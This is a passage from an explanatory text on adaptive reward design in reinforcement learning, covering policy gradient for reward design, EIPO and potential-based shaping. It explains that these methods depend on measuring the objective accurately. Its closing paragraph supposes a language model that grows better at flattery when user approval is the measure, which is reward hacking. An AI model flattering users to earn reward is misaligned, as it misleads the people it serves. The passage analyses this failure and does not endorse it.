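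All the methods that adjust a reward require the designer to be able to measure the objective as the agent improves. Policy gradient for reward design uses the designer's reward at every step, the learned rewards depend on the task reward, and EIPO compares two policies by their task scores. EIPO's comparison resembles the earlier test for failure, which checks whether the agent would do better with the plain objective. Potential-based shaping needs no such comparison, but its guarantee is of little use unless the agent's reward also includes the objective.

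These methods can't improve a bonus if the agent never achieves the objective. In policy gradient for reward design, *r* is then always zero, so the weights don't change. The designer therefore has to supply an initial bonus good enough to produce the first successes.

Designers who reward a language model for its own confidence usually lack correct answers to check it against. A small set of checked answers was enough for Shafayat and colleagues to decide when to stop training, and such a set might also be enough to adjust the reward's weight.

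The measurement must also stay accurate as the agent becomes more capable. If the measure is users' approval and a language model gets better at flattery, an adaptive method will strengthen whatever reward produces the flattery. The measurement behind the human taste for sugar is accurate but too slow to keep up with changes in the food supply.
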